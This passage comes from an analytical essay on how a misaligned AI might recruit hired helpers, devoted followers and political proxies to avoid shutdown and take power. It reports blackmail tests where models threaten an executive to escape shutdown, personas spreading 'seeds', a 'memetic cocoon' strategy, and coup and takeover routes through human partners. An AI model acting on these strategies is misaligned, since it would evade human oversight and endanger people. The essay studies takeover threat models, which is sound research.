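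The sabotage has also done limited damage. It has burned buildings and frightened people, but it hasn't brought down a government. One person can commit arson in a single night, while holding territory requires many people to turn up every day, even when they might be shot at.

### Dishonesty through a machine

Machines might make it easier for people to do wrong. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025. In the main task, people earned more for reporting higher rolls of a die. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Other participants delegated the reporting to a machine by setting a dial somewhere between "maximise accuracy" and "maximise profit", so they could get it to cheat without telling it to lie. Only 12 to 16% of them chose full accuracy.

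That result is most relevant to people who think they are using an AI. An ambitious official could ask an AI to end a rival's career without saying how. The AI might then forge documents, which the official might never have ordered.

Köbis and colleagues also compared how language models and people responded when told to cheat fully for somebody else. The models usually obeyed, while the people did so less than half the time. Those instructions came from people, so the comparison doesn't settle how workers would respond to an AI employer. In separate experiments published in 2024, Margarita Leib, Köbis and others gave participants advice before a similar task. Advice to lie made participants less honest, whether a person or a language model had written it, and knowing that it came from a machine made no difference.

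The amounts were small, and no particular person suffered. Still, the experiments suggest that an AI couldn't count on ordinary workers to follow openly dishonest orders, but that people won't resist bad advice just because it comes from software.

### Blackmail and deception

An AI that can't hire someone might threaten them. In 2025 Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

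The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to protect itself, so these figures aren't estimates of how often a model would blackmail a real person. They do show that the models could work out how to use a secret without anyone suggesting it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, almost never blackmailed anyone in such tests, but it often recognised that it was being tested. Good behaviour by later models in a famous test is therefore only modestly reassuring. In July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software maintainer.

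Even a successful threat produces an unreliable helper. A clerk whom an AI is blackmailing wants it to fail. She may work slowly, make deliberate mistakes or go to the police once she fears them less than exposure. She can also end the AI's hold on her by confessing, and each further demand gives her another reason to risk that. If the AI publishes the secret, it has nothing left to threaten her with, and she has little reason to stay silent.

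Blackmail works much better for a single quick act, such as copying a file or leaving a door unlocked. It might also keep somebody quiet, since staying quiet takes no effort. The fictional executive could have postponed the shutdown, but his colleagues could have ordered it again the next day.

Deceived helpers have no reason to resist until they learn the truth. In March 2025 a bomb killed a 17-year-old in the Ukrainian city of Ivano-Frankivsk and badly injured a younger boy. Ukraine's security service said Russian agents had recruited the two online and detonated the device remotely while they were carrying it. If so, the boys probably thought they would be paid to plant a bomb, and their recruiters lied only about what would happen to them. Recruiters can repeat such a lie to people who haven't heard about earlier cases, but publicity makes recruiting harder.

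### Hired hands and the five functions

Hired people could supply most of an AI's early resources, but whatever they buy or rent for it would be in their names. A man who legally owns a company with ten million dollars in its account may decide to keep the money, and the AI would have little legal recourse.

Hired people are most useful for physical work. The shop in San Francisco is a small example, and the building trade is a larger one. How much an AI can do through hired people depends on how well it can describe the job, check the result and catch mistakes. Luna and Mona did this badly, but better models should improve on them.

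Hired people can help an AI avoid shutdown mainly before anyone is looking for it. An ordinary security guard will keep burglars out but has no reason to stop police who arrive with a court order, and doubling the guard's pay might not change that.

Overcoming opposition with hired people is harder still. Money can buy arson, espionage and some fighters, but soldiers who serve only for pay may change sides or steal the payroll. In June 2023 the Wagner group, a private army that the Russian state had funded, mutinied and marched towards Moscow. Russia had an army, police and courts to use against the mutineers, but an AI whose only defenders were hired would have nobody to send against them if they mutinied.

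Keeping infrastructure running is ordinary paid work that people could do for the AI, as long as it hasn't killed them. These workers would need to be able to buy food with their wages, so the AI would also have to keep banks, shops and farms working.

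## People who help from conviction or attachment

People who love an AI, or who think that switching it off would be murder, might take serious risks to help it avoid shutdown or overcome opposition. Few people would take such risks for money. A hired guard won't hold off police who come to shut the AI down, for example, but someone who loves it or thinks shutdown is murder might try to, even without pay.

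### Four reasons to side with an AI

People who help an AI out of affection are attached to that particular AI. Someone who talked to a chatbot every night through a divorce may be grateful to it, even if she knows it is software. She wants that AI to keep running, but she may have no views about AI in general and may dislike other models.

Other people believe that AIs are being wronged and deserve rights. They argue that if a system can suffer, mistreating it is wrong whatever it is made of. Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI can suffer, and humans have often ignored suffering that was inconvenient, so these people think we should be cautious. Most of them want laws and better treatment for AIs, which is compatible with wanting strict human control.

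Successionists believe that AI should eventually take humanity's place. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn by trial and error, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for this succession instead of resisting it. On this view AIs are humanity's offspring, and parents don't expect to control their children forever. If what matters is understanding or happiness, a successor might have far more of it than we do. Critics reply that it might have no experiences at all, and that the people it replaced would have had no say. But Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that any change should be voluntary, which seems to rule out helping an AI seize power.

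Finally, some people think AI would govern better than humans. Human rulers start wars, take bribes and give jobs to their relatives, and an AI might do none of these things. People who believe this want human lives to go well, so they would have strong reason to oppose extinction. Many would also want to be able to vote the AI out if it governed badly, which a takeover would prevent.

These motives would help an AI at different stages. People's affection for the AI helps it avoid shutdown. A belief in AI rights might lead an engineer to let it escape, and a preference for AI rule might lead an official to help it overcome opposition. Only successionism, the view that AI should replace humanity, is readily compatible with human extinction, and most successionists would presumably still object to being killed.

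### From an opinion to a crime

Many people hold milder versions of these views. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, 38% of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI. Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public in 2024. In both groups, more people supported protecting the welfare of AIs that have experiences than opposed it, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. In a 2021 poll by IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans favoured giving some of their parliament's seats to an AI.

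It is harder to estimate how many people want AI to succeed humanity. The evidence on how many AI researchers agree with Sutton is mostly anecdotal, and pollsters usually ask the public about banning or fearing AI, not about welcoming it as a successor. The idea probably has little popular support, since 63% of Americans in the Sentience Institute's survey wanted to ban smarter-than-human AI.

Respondents did not have to act on any of these answers. Animal rights offers a rough idea of how many people do act on their opinions. In a 2008 Gallup poll, a quarter of Americans, or about 57 million adults, said animals should have the same rights as people. The FBI estimated that the two main radical animal-rights and environmental groups committed about 600 crimes in the United States between 1996 and early 2002, or about 100 a year. That is roughly one crime a year for every half a million people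 who held the opinion.

The comparison makes the earlier guess that one user in 100,000 would knowingly help an AI take power seem too high, since 100 crimes a year is only one for every 2.3 million adults. But many more people may be willing to commit a crime than ever do, and an AI, unlike an animal, could contact its sympathisers, suggest a plan and answer their questions at any hour.

### Companions and the campaign to keep GPT-4o

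Attachment to AI is already common in a weak form. In a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social ties to AI or uses for it.

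The Gallup figures don't show that a generation is devoted to AI. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, and in most countries people with an AI companion most often rated its quality as medium. People who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this use was a cause or a result of their loneliness. Chatting to a companion app is also very different from breaking the law for it.

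A better test came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that many users found unusually warm, with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The campaigners objected that most of the other 99.9% were free users who had no access to it.

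| What people did | How many |
|---|---|
| Chose GPT-4o each day, early 2026 | 100,000 to 800,000, depending on which count of ChatGPT's users the 0.1% refers to |
| Signed a petition to keep it | More than 22,000 |
| Posted under #keep4o on X, August 2025 to March 2026 | 6,270 accounts, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages |
| Asked for the model's permanent preservation or independent use | 976 of those posts |
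| Protested in the street | Unknown |

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gives the lower estimate of daily users in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. The petition figure comes from razomua.media's *Over 22,000 signatures to keep GPT‑4o*, and the post count comes from Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). PiunikaWeb (2026) reported plans for demonstrations at OpenAI's headquarters, but it isn't clear how many people came.

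The #keep4o campaigners used the methods of angry customers. Their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) demanded access to GPT-4o, an apology, and the public release of the model's weights, the numbers that would let anyone run it. It threatened mass subscription cancellations and appealed to regulators. It also argued that disabled users relied on the model and that calling this an addiction was insulting.

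Many of the campaigners had reasons other than love for the model. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) found signs of attachment in about 27% of 1,482 posts from the first nine days, and signs of dependence on the model for work in about 13%. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others wanted to choose the tool they paid for. In Wu's larger collection, the most common demand was for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility. A language model sorted those posts, and the checks on its accuracy are still incomplete.

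The August protest led OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available for another six months, and there is no sign that the model organised it. For an AI that wants to avoid shutdown, that result matters more than the number of tearful posts. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that such attachment is itself a safety concern, because it leads users to oppose a model's retirement. But OpenAI gave way when doing so only meant keeping an old product on sale. It would have had much stronger reasons to refuse if it had believed GPT-4o was dangerous, and in February it retired the model despite the protests.

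### People who speak for an AI persona

Some users have gone further and worked for an AI without pay. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an online essay, describes a pattern its author found by looking through hundreds of Reddit accounts, mostly from April 2025 onwards. A user announces that a chatbot, usually GPT-4o, has "awakened" as a named persona. The user then posts the persona's messages, often about spirals and consciousness, until the account contains little else. Some users spread "seeds", prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots, or "spores", files for reviving a persona on another company's model. Others campaign for AI rights.

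CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that the persona began to direct a project in about 30% of cases. That figure covers only the cases somebody noticed, and nobody knows how many other users had a similar conversation and closed the window. The essay also describes manifestos about replacing our civilisation, with protocols for doing it, and calls them very silly.

These users gave up time and some of their reputation, and kept posting after moderators removed their messages. They were much more committed than people who sign a petition, but copying text into Reddit is legal and safe. It also isn't clear that the personas had any aim of their own. Those that rejected the spiral beliefs seemed to be mirroring their users' opinions, so a persona may often reinforce views its user already holds. Many of these users may have thought they were helping a fellow being in trouble, which is a decent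 motive even if they were mistaken.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. One had come to believe that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees therefore had to be killed. This person died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. When users in the study disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in about a third of cases.

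Moore and colleagues looked for people who had suffered harm, so we can't estimate from their sample how common such cases are. The cases do show that a chatbot can reinforce the belief that violence on an AI's behalf is justified. But people in such distress need help, and they would make poor conspirators. A plan that depended on them would probably be discovered quickly, although one person acting alone could still kill someone.

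### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group led by Shoko Asahara, shows what much stronger commitment can achieve. By the mid-1990s it had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, and it was extremely rich for its size. Its members included a heart surgeon and several scientists with postgraduate training. Some were willing to kill for Asahara, who predicted an apocalypse and planned to replace the Japanese government.

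The group tried legal methods first, running 25 candidates in the 1990 general election, but all of them lost. It then worked for years on chemical and biological weapons. Its biological attacks aren't known to have killed anyone, but its nerve gas killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 14 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and injured thousands. Police raided the group's buildings two days after the subway attack and arrested Asahara in May.

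Aum kept its secrets surprisingly well. In November 1989 its members murdered a lawyer who opposed the group, along with his wife and baby son, and nobody was charged for more than five years. One of the killers sent the police a map showing where the baby was buried, but they searched and found nothing. This fits Hagen's objection that one leak often isn't enough to expose a conspiracy.

Everything else went badly. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study, concluded that the strict hierarchy helped Aum start and fund its weapons projects but made the weapons harder to develop. The subway attack was meant partly to distract the police from an expected raid, but it led thousands of officers to raid the group. Aum killed far fewer people than the tens of thousands that mark the lowest grade of catastrophe, and it never threatened to take over Japan.

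An AI could correct some of these weaknesses. It could supply expertise that Aum's scientists lacked, and it might abandon a failing project sooner than Asahara did, so Aum's failure is less reassuring than it used to be. An AI would find it harder to reproduce the commitment, because Aum's most devoted members lived together, gave up their property and cut themselves off from their families. A user who adores a chatbot usually still deals with colleagues, a landlord and family. An AI would still have to protect its followers once the police knew who they were.

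### The memetic cocoon

A small secret group may be the wrong way to use conviction. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* argues that an AI too weak to seize power would do better to build broad public support first. The argument has five steps:

1. For some years, AI understands people very well but can't safely seize infrastructure.
2. The limits on AI depend on what a society values, and values can change.
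3. A sizeable minority of people take up new beliefs easily.
4. Politicians, companies and other institutions start to serve that minority because they gain from doing so.
5. People then loosen the limits themselves, and the AI never has to break them.

In the essay, an AI can run only in one large data centre. It could try to win over the company's staff, but unless it persuaded them all almost at once, the company would split, and alarmed outsiders could still shut it down. It therefore tries to give as many people as possible a reason not to want it shut down. It offers believers a religion and the middle class a story about prospering in partnership with AI, and it tells the powerful that they can't win and should join in.

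The author thinks people are good at noticing open threats but bad at noticing slow changes in belief. A commenter on the essay adds that a company could use its chatbot to move public opinion in its favour, even if the AI itself isn't scheming.

The second step is the most convincing, because societies do change what they allow. The third depends on the author's estimate, given without a source, that 25 to 30% of the public switch readily to fanatical beliefs. The argument works only if AI progress stays slow and, as the author accepts, one AI is well ahead of its rivals.

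Changing a society's values also usually takes much longer than GPT-4o lasted in ChatGPT. Wu calculates that GPT-4o was the default model for 451 days and left the service 641 days after its release, after its admirers had delayed its removal by six months. An AI that planned to change a society's values would need successors that shared its aims, or enough support within its first year to stop its maker from replacing it.

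### A takeover in which every visible actor is human

If such a movement grew large enough, it could do more than protect a data centre. Daniel Kokotajlo has described a takeover in which an AI persuades people to conquer the world for it. The soldiers, engineers, accountants and weapons researchers are all human. Kokotajlo calls this an AI takeover because the winners are carrying out the AI's wishes, even though it looks like one group of people defeating the others.

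People would perform all five functions in this takeover, so it wouldn't require robots, hacking or new technology. It would also be hard to recognise. Citizens who would fight an army of machines might treat a human movement as ordinary politics, and some would vote for it. If the AI's role became known, the movement's supporters might see nothing wrong with taking good advice from a machine.

An AI would have difficulty getting enough people to fight. The shifts in opinion seen in lab experiments mostly faded, and they were far too small to make somebody risk death. Searching for people who were already willing wouldn't find enough for an army. The AI could instead take up an existing cause, as human agitators do, and give it better strategy and propaganda. The followers would then be fighting for their nation or religion. Some wouldn't know an AI was involved, so they wouldn't count as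 willing collaborators, and the AI would have to steer their victory towards its own ends without their noticing.

Kokotajlo also considers a version in which the AI has no goals. People use persuasive software on themselves to become more devoted to what they already believe, and the most fanatical group wins. That could also be a disaster, but it falls outside this question because no AI would be attempting anything.

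### Updates, quarrels and backlash

Followers may be attached to a product that its maker can change overnight. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that it was switching some emotional conversations with GPT-4o to other models partway through, and it later retired GPT-4o. A company that noticed a dangerous following could do the same. Affection for one model also doesn't transfer easily to another, since many of GPT-4o's admirers detested its replacement.

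This objection is strong while the AI runs only on its maker's servers, but an escaped AI could offer its admirers the companion the company took away, and some would accept. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o at home, and spores are a similar attempt. The petition *Save GPT-4o* (2026) asked OpenAI to release the model so that others could keep it going. Beliefs about AI rights or AI government don't depend on any one model, so no update would remove them.

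Movements also split. After Asahara's arrest, what remained of Aum eventually divided into rival groups, and people who write spiral manifestos each tend to invent their own doctrine. An AI could talk to every faction separately and tell each what it wanted to hear. But followers take screenshots, and a believer who saw the version written for the powerful, which describes the religion as a useful fiction, might become the movement's most effective enemy.

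Small concessions could also divide a movement. Another suggestion in the comments on the cocoon essay is to guarantee that companies will archive retired models, which might satisfy people who worry about AIs' welfare and separate them from anyone who wants an AI in charge. *Save GPT-4o* praises Anthropic for promising to preserve its models' weights.

Public sympathy for AI would also create opposition. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 69% of Americans supported a ban on sentient AI, nearly twice the share that supported rights for it. A visible movement demanding freedom for a powerful AI would frighten many people who had paid no attention before. The cocoon essay answers that attacking a large movement is politically risky because its members are voters and customers. Governments often do leave an organised minority alone when the majority cares less about the issue.

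That answer works for a movement that wants its chatbot back, but less well once the movement wants the AI beyond anyone's control, because the majority then has much more to lose. If a quarter of the country supported the AI and most of the rest opposed it, the AI would still need support from people who command soldiers and police.

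## Leaders, factions and states as partners

A minister who runs the police can make sure they never shut an AI down. An AI with one partner like that would need far fewer hired guards and devoted admirers.

A proxy is a powerful person or group through whom an AI acts. It could be a president, a general, the head of a company, a party faction or a government. One proxy can replace thousands of helpers because thousands of people already follow the proxy's orders. If a president declares a data centre a military site, soldiers will guard it, engineers will connect it to the grid and prosecutors will charge anyone who breaks in. They will do this because it is their job, and none of them has to know that an AI suggested the declaration.

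Bengio and colleagues note in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI that influences the leaders of a strict hierarchy doesn't have to influence everyone below them. They add that autocracies lack some checks and balances and are therefore more likely to take unwarranted risks that help a rogue AI gain power.

### What each side offers

Suppose the dictator in Bengio and colleagues' example is losing a border war. The AI offers to plan his campaigns and find the enemy's supply lines in exchange for a data centre beside a dam, a law that makes the site a state secret, and a regiment to guard it. The dictator knows he is dealing with an AI and accepts because he wants to win the war.

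| Partner | What the AI could offer | What the partner could give | Main difficulty for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler of a small state | Income, new industry, surveillance of opponents | Land, electricity, legal protection | Stronger countries can threaten or invade |
| Ambitious general | Information about rivals, a workable plan | Soldiers | Other officers may refuse to join |
| Opposition politician | Money, strategy, propaganda | Very little until he wins | Most never win |
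| Head of an AI company | A lead over competitors | Servers, and a say in how later models are trained | Staff who know what to look for |

In any of these bargains, the AI must offer something its partner can't easily get elsewhere. A dictator can already hire human strategists and pay for a commercial AI. A rogue AI might be better than either, or it might be willing to do things that commercial models refuse to, such as planning a coup or forging evidence against a judge. It would still compete with models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

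A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asked what an AI would do with political power if it couldn't yet run civilisation without people. Another replied that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the deployment of robots that could replace people, and then take over. A proxy who controlled a country's budget could order the robot factories himself.

### Backing many people at once

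The AI in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* backs many ambitious people because most of them will never come to power. If each of 50 politicians in 50 countries has an independent 2% chance of taking control of their country, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

Backing many politicians also raises the risk of exposure. If each of the 50 also has a 2% chance of revealing who is behind them, the chance that at least one does is also about 64%. The politicians the AI drops are the most likely to talk, since they have a grievance and may have kept the messages. The AI could limit the damage by using a different false identity with each politician, but it would eventually have to tell the winner the truth or keep deceiving him.

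Much also depends on which country the winner controls. A friendly government in a small country could help an AI avoid shutdown, but it couldn't defeat the rest of the world. The essay responds that twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever the military needed, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb, and that an AI could use such power to build what it needs to stop depending on humans. That may work if other governments leave the country alone for long enough.

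The essay describes the heads of AI companies as the first and most obvious targets. They expect AI to turn out well and, like anyone, are biased towards things they helped to create. An AI that controlled such a company could hide spyware in the code its models write for customers and look for recruits among its chatbot's users. The head of the company could help without wanting a catastrophe, perhaps just by believing that the model was trustworthy and overruling employees who disagreed, although some of those employees would probably go to a newspaper.

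### How Cortés found an army

The Spanish conquest of Mexico is the best-known case of a few outsiders gaining power over millions of people through local allies. Hernán Cortés landed in April 1519 with 450 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to the Macmillan textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. The Aztec Empire had several million inhabitants, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, was one of the largest cities in the world. But the empire's rulers, the Mexica, had many enemies because they took tribute from the peoples they had conquered and captives from their neighbours for sacrifice.

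Tlaxcala, a city-state that had held out against the empire for decades, at first fought the Spaniards. According to *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule*, the council then debated whether to keep fighting the Spaniards or join them against the emperor Moctezuma, and chose to join them. Cortés entered Tenochtitlan that November with a few hundred Spaniards and about 6,000 native warriors, and took Moctezuma hostage.

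The following summer the Mexica drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses. His campaign would probably have ended there if the Tlaxcalans hadn't sheltered him. When he attacked the city again in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and 75,000 native warriors, though other estimates of his allies run as high as 200,000. The city fell in August.

The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to ally with Spain, but they misjudged their partner. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021) that victorious city-states in the region usually demanded tribute and left the losers to run their own affairs. Nothing in the Tlaxcalans' experience would have warned them that Spain was building an empire that controlled its subjects directly.

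Their treatment afterwards was mixed. After beating its old enemy, Tlaxcala spent the rest of the sixteenth century pressing for semi-independent status, and its soldiers fought for Spain from Central America to what is now the south-western United States. The Benson Latin American Collection's *Invasion of Mexico* describes a painted record that the Tlaxcalans sent to the Spanish Crown when they asked for an exemption from tribute, citing their military help.

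### Kokotajlo's lesson and the historians' corrections

In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo used Cortés to argue that a small AI could take over the world without overwhelming advantages. He also cited Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque. Pizarro arrived in the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured its emperor and ruled for a time through puppets. Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who sometimes had more cannon than he did.

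Kokotajlo thinks conquerors such as Cortés had somewhat better technology, strategy and diplomacy than the people they conquered, but nothing close to godlike abilities. They also knew little about the places they invaded and fought among themselves. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico, so he gives much of the credit to cunning and experience. AIs with a similar advantage might work through people by advising one side in a human war. By the end of the war the AIs would be in charge, and people who obeyed them would put down rebellions by those who didn't.

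Kokotajlo warned that he was no historian, but in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that he had since read some history books and hadn't changed his overall opinion. His earlier claim that conquistadors had few failures to set against their successes is doubtful. For example, Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés in 1520, led about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico.

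Disease is a more serious problem for his argument. Smallpox arrived with Narváez's ships in the spring of 1520. The historian Francis Brooks argued that the outbreak was mild, but McCaa (1995), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, checked the Spanish and native sources and concluded that it was several times deadlier than smallpox in Europe, though it killed less than half the population. The outbreak killed Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had driven the Spaniards out, after only 80 days in power. It also killed native lords on both sides, and Cortés had the extraordinary luck of being able to appoint some of their successors, including leaders of his own allies.

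Kokotajlo replies that smallpox struck Cortés's allies too and that Albuquerque succeeded without a plague. That is fair, but Albuquerque captured ports, which is much easier than ruling an empire. The cases are good evidence that a small force with modest advantages can win when its opponents are already in trouble, but weaker evidence about what it could do in ordinary times.

Other historians object to calling the Spaniards a small force. Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, according to a Publishers Weekly review, that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between native peoples pursuing their own political aims. On this account, a huge coalition beat the Mexica, and the Spaniards ended up at the head of it. This is a more useful precedent than Kokotajlo's for an AI with no army, because the AI wouldn't have to beat anyone by itself, though it would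 have to be useful to the side that was going to win and hard to get rid of afterwards.

Full control also took far longer than the two years needed to capture the capital. Some Maya states survived into the early twentieth century, as Restall points out in a passage reproduced in *Spanish Conquest Never Complete* (2012). Most native people under Spanish rule went on living in their own communities, under their own elders, for centuries. The Spaniards generally preferred this because they depended on native farmers for food. An AI could also leave town councils and courts alone, provided none of them could remove it.

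| Feature of the conquest | Does it carry over to an AI? |
|---|---|
| Allies joined to defeat an existing enemy | Yes; any country has factions that want to beat each other |
| Allies judged the newcomer by partners they already knew | Probably; nobody has experience of a superintelligent ally |
| The newcomers kept local institutions running | Yes, and an AI without robots would have to |
| An epidemic killed rulers at a convenient moment | Only as luck, unless the AI could cause a comparable crisis |
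| The newcomers had some soldiers of their own | No; an AI without robots needs its host's soldiers, as well as its host's electricity |
| More Spaniards kept arriving | Perhaps; an AI can copy itself if it has the chips |

An AI would differ greatly from Cortés in its need for electricity. When Cortés lost the capital, he and his men could walk to Tlaxcala. A host who turned against an AI could shut it down the same day by cutting off its power, unless it had copies elsewhere.

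### Soldiers and officials who can't refuse

A proxy still needs people to carry out its orders, and people have stopped coups by refusing, even when the plotters had plenty of tanks. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent armoured columns into Moscow. The KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how advanced AI could remove this protection. The plotters they have in mind are human, mostly heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. They describe three ways in which AI would help:

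- **Singular loyalty.** An institution replaces its staff with AIs that obey one person. A head of state might insist that military robots follow his orders as commander-in-chief, and in a crisis nobody may settle what they should do when his orders are illegal.
- **Secret loyalties.** An AI appears to serve its institution but works for somebody else. The head of an AI company could have its systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after, until the armed forces bought it.
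- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design, and use it to outmanoeuvre everyone who might stop them.

The three reinforce each other. For example, someone with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to hide a secret loyalty from outside inspectors, who would have weaker tools.

A coup plotter wouldn't have to automate the whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Suppose a coup needs ten units to obey, and each human commander has an independent 70% chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If machines that always obey replace eight of the units, only two commanders can refuse, and the chance rises to 49%. In reality, commanders watch each other, so their decisions wouldn't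 be independent, but each replacement would still remove someone who could refuse.

Before armies have such machines, plotters could exploit officers' trust in their AI advisers. In one of the study's scenarios, most of a country's officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. The plotters hack it, and it tells all of these officers at the same time that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Officers who might have resisted then think they would be alone.

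This makes it easier for an AI with its own aims to find a proxy, because the proxy would need less support. A president whose generals despise him is a poor partner today, but he would be a much better one if he could replace them. Davidson and colleagues also consider a coup whose plotters unknowingly use an AI that only pretends to share their goals. The coup might succeed until the AI seized power itself. In that case, the AI would have needed the president mainly to sign a single order putting it in charge of the weapons.

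The study assumes AI far more capable than any that existed when it was published. The military routes mostly depend on robots that can fully replace soldiers, which no army has. The political routes could become dangerous sooner because they don't need robots. According to the study, secret loyalties would have been very hard to insert into a major model unnoticed in 2025.

### Who is using whom

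When a person and an AI work together to seize power, it can be impossible to tell for years which is using the other, because they act the same way in either case as long as both want the same thing. For example, a dictator might order more data centres to help him watch his opponents, and the AI would benefit from every one.

Disagreements are better evidence of who is in control. If the dictator orders the AI to give up half its computing power, and it does, he is probably still in control. But a patient AI would avoid disagreements over anything it cared about and give way on the rest. A president who has overruled his AI on fifty small matters may feel in charge, even if the AI cared only about its data centres and so had no reason to resist him on any of them.

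A ruler's control over an AI depends on what he would lose by switching it off. If he could carry on with human advisers, the AI is a tool. If his police, his propaganda and his army's communications all run on it, he can't switch it off without falling from power, even if he discovers that it has been lying to him. He can become this dependent without anyone deciding on it, and he may not notice.

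People have made this mistake with human partners. In January 1933 Franz von Papen, a former German chancellor, helped put Hitler in office in a cabinet with only two other Nazis. Papen believed that the conservatives could control Hitler. By the summer of 1934 Hitler had banned every other party, and Papen was under house arrest.

Arresting a general may end the plot if he is using the AI. But if the AI is using him, it may have other proxies, and the arrest would only make it more careful with the next one.

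### When nobody has to be recruited

At the far end of this range, no AI has to recruit anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control because companies, governments and cultural institutions hand over more and more work to AI for ordinary reasons. For example, a bank might let an AI approve loans because it makes fewer mistakes than the staff, and its competitors would then have to do the same or charge more. A ministry might use AI to draft regulations, then to answer objections to them, and after some years nobody there could do the work without it.

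Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people partly because institutions need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, institutions need people less, and ordinary people are less able to make demands. Davidson and colleagues compare this to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals become less accountable because they don't depend on their citizens for revenue.

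Institutions can hand decisions to AI even if no AI wants power. That alone is a passive loss of control, which is outside the question here. But the more decisions they hand over, the fewer proxies an AI with its own aims would have to find. If a ministry had already given such an AI authority over the power grid to save money, the AI wouldn't need to bribe a minister for it.

A democracy could take the authority back, and because the process is slow and public, people have years to notice it. But there may be no moment when resisting seems worthwhile. Voters who object to one AI loan officer will sound unreasonable, and by the time there are millions, the people who knew how to approve loans will have retired. How easily the process can be reversed depends largely on whether institutions keep people who can still do the work, and companies have little financial reason to do so.

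### The market for power

The friend whose objections prompted *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* thinks there is "mostly an efficient market for power". Bargains disappear in an efficient financial market because so many people are looking for them, and power may work similarly. If taking over a country were easy, some ambitious person would already have done it, and anyone who gains power quickly alarms others, who unite against them. People also notice when something strange is going on and adapt, whereas a hacked computer stays hacked until somebody repairs it.

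There is a good deal of truth in this. Napoleon defeated several coalitions, but his enemies kept forming new ones until they beat him for good in 1815. An AI's rivals would also have AI, and one commenter suggests that if everyone became equally persuasive, more people would compete for power, which would spread it more evenly.

But the essay replies that revolutions are common, and that many dictators have taken power and kept it until they died. The conquest of Mexico also suggests that people unite against whoever looks most dangerous, which may help a newcomer. Tlaxcala joined Cortés because it feared the Mexica more. After driving the Spaniards out in 1520, the Mexica tried to rally all the native kingdoms against them, McCaa writes, but the Tlaxcalan lord Maxixcatzin persuaded his people to stay with Cortés. By the time the Spaniards were obviously the greater threat, no native power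 was left that could lead a coalition. An AI acting through a human proxy would be even harder to recognize as the main threat, because the proxy's rivals would be busy opposing him.

The reply works better within one country than between countries. If the leader of a moderately powerful state suddenly acquired advanced weapons and an enormous data centre, his neighbours would want to know why, and the great powers could bomb the site. An AI would be safer with a proxy in a country too strong to attack. Davidson and colleagues warn that very fast AI progress could make one country so dominant that a coup there might lead to control of the rest of the world.

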